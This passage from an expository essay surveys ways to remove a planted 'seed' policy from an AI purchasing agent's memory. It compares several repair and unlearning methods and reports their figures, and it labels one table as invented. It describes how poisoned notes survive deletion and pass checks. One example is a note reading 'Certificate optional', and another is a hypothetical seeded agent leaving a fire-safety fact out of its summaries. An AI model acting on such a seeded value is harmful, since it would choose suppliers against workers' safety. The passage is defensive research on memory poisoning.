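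These scores measure recall of facts. Re-derivation could work less well for values, because the surviving records include the agent's own actions. Given a week's emails and a confirmed order from Factory C, a model that never saw the seed may well write "Ordered from Factory C, lowest unit price" again. Under replay, the agent would make the choice again instead of only describing it. If the orders were real, the new summary is true, but it may still encourage the agent to continue the pattern.

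Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) order the operations more carefully in *MEMOREPAIR*. Their software withdraws every descendant of the deleted item before it repairs anything, so the agent can't use a contaminated note in the meantime. It then rebuilds what it can, starting with the notes that others depend on, and returns a rebuilt note to use only if it passes a set of checks. In six memory systems without this kind of repair, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. With the repair, none did, a result guaranteed by the initial withdrawal.

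The rebuilding was much less complete. After a deletion, the software restored 22.4% of the items it had marked as repairable in a tool-use benchmark and 5.1% in a long-term memory benchmark. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many of the items couldn't exist without the deleted one as input. Re-derivation did better partly because its task was easier. A summary of surviving messages can leave something out, but a stored procedure can't run if an input it needs has been deleted.

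A rebuilt note can pass the checks and still contain the seed. A check of format alone passed 88.6% of bad repairs, and a check of task performance alone passed 29.8%, although the two together caught all of them. The note "Rank bids by unit price. Certificate optional" would pass both checks unless someone had included a safety test, because it is well formed and leads to orders that arrive on time.

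The method also depends on a complete record of lineage. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did. A single lost link can hide a note and everything written from it. At the clothing company, a link could be lost whenever an employee copied the supplier policy into a new document by hand.

### Sparing notes that have other sources

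The agentic unlearning method of Wang and colleagues, which cleans an agent's memory before its weights, is designed to preserve more of the agent's other memories. It uses reference counts to find and remove notes that depend only on deleted material, keeps notes that also have other sources, and marks the agent's reflections as outdated. On one set of medical questions, the memory's accuracy on the material to be forgotten fell from 78% to 14%, while its accuracy on other material rose from 54% to 56%.

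That works for a patient's diagnosis recorded in its own entry, but a seeded value is usually mixed with other information. Each of the purchasing agent's summaries drew on both the seed and that week's bids. Because the bids remain valid, the method would treat the summaries as shared and keep them, including the choices the seed had biased. The paper's formal definition is stricter than its procedure because it requires removing every descendant, even those with other sources.

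*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses lineage to restrict what an agent may do. Notes that descend from an untrusted source stay readable, but the software labels them and can refuse sensitive actions that rely on them. Deleting a record adds a marker to a permanent log, where the original remains. Such a system could stop the purchasing agent from sending an order based on the contaminated policy, but it wouldn't return the agent to baseline. The model would still read the policy and could follow it in an action nobody had classed as sensitive, such as ranking bids for a human buyer.

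### Influence left behind and learning lost

Narrow deletion may leave the seed's influence in shared notes, and complete deletion destroys things the agent learned legitimately. The experimenter can measure both errors by comparing the agent with the same twin. The residual ratio for choices between price and safety measures the influence that remains. The agent's performance relative to the twin on a task the seed should not affect, such as predicting which deliveries will be late, measures the learning lost. The figures below are invented.

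| Treatment of the purchasing agent | Residual ratio | Late deliveries predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the seed only | 0.70 | 80% |
| Delete everything written with the seed in view | 0.05 | 52% |
| The same, then write the notes again | 0.20 | 78% |
| Copy in the twin's memory store | 0 | 80% |

An experimenter testing whether values can return to baseline would use the twin's store as the reference and treat the other rows as results. A company without a twin has to decide which error is worse. With ratios like these, if workers' safety depended on the agent's choices, the company might accept losing its delivery notes and rewrite only the notes that had no part in choosing suppliers.

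Sorting the notes into factual and value-laden ones is hard because an agent's values also affect which facts it writes down. Suppose a supplier's email in week three mentioned a blocked fire exit. The twin recorded it, but the seeded agent, which cared mainly about price, left it out of its summary. Nothing in the summary shows the omission, and deleting the summary doesn't restore the missing fact. The agent can recover it only by writing a new summary from the original email, so a company that wants to be able to restore its agent has to keep the emails as well as the lineage.
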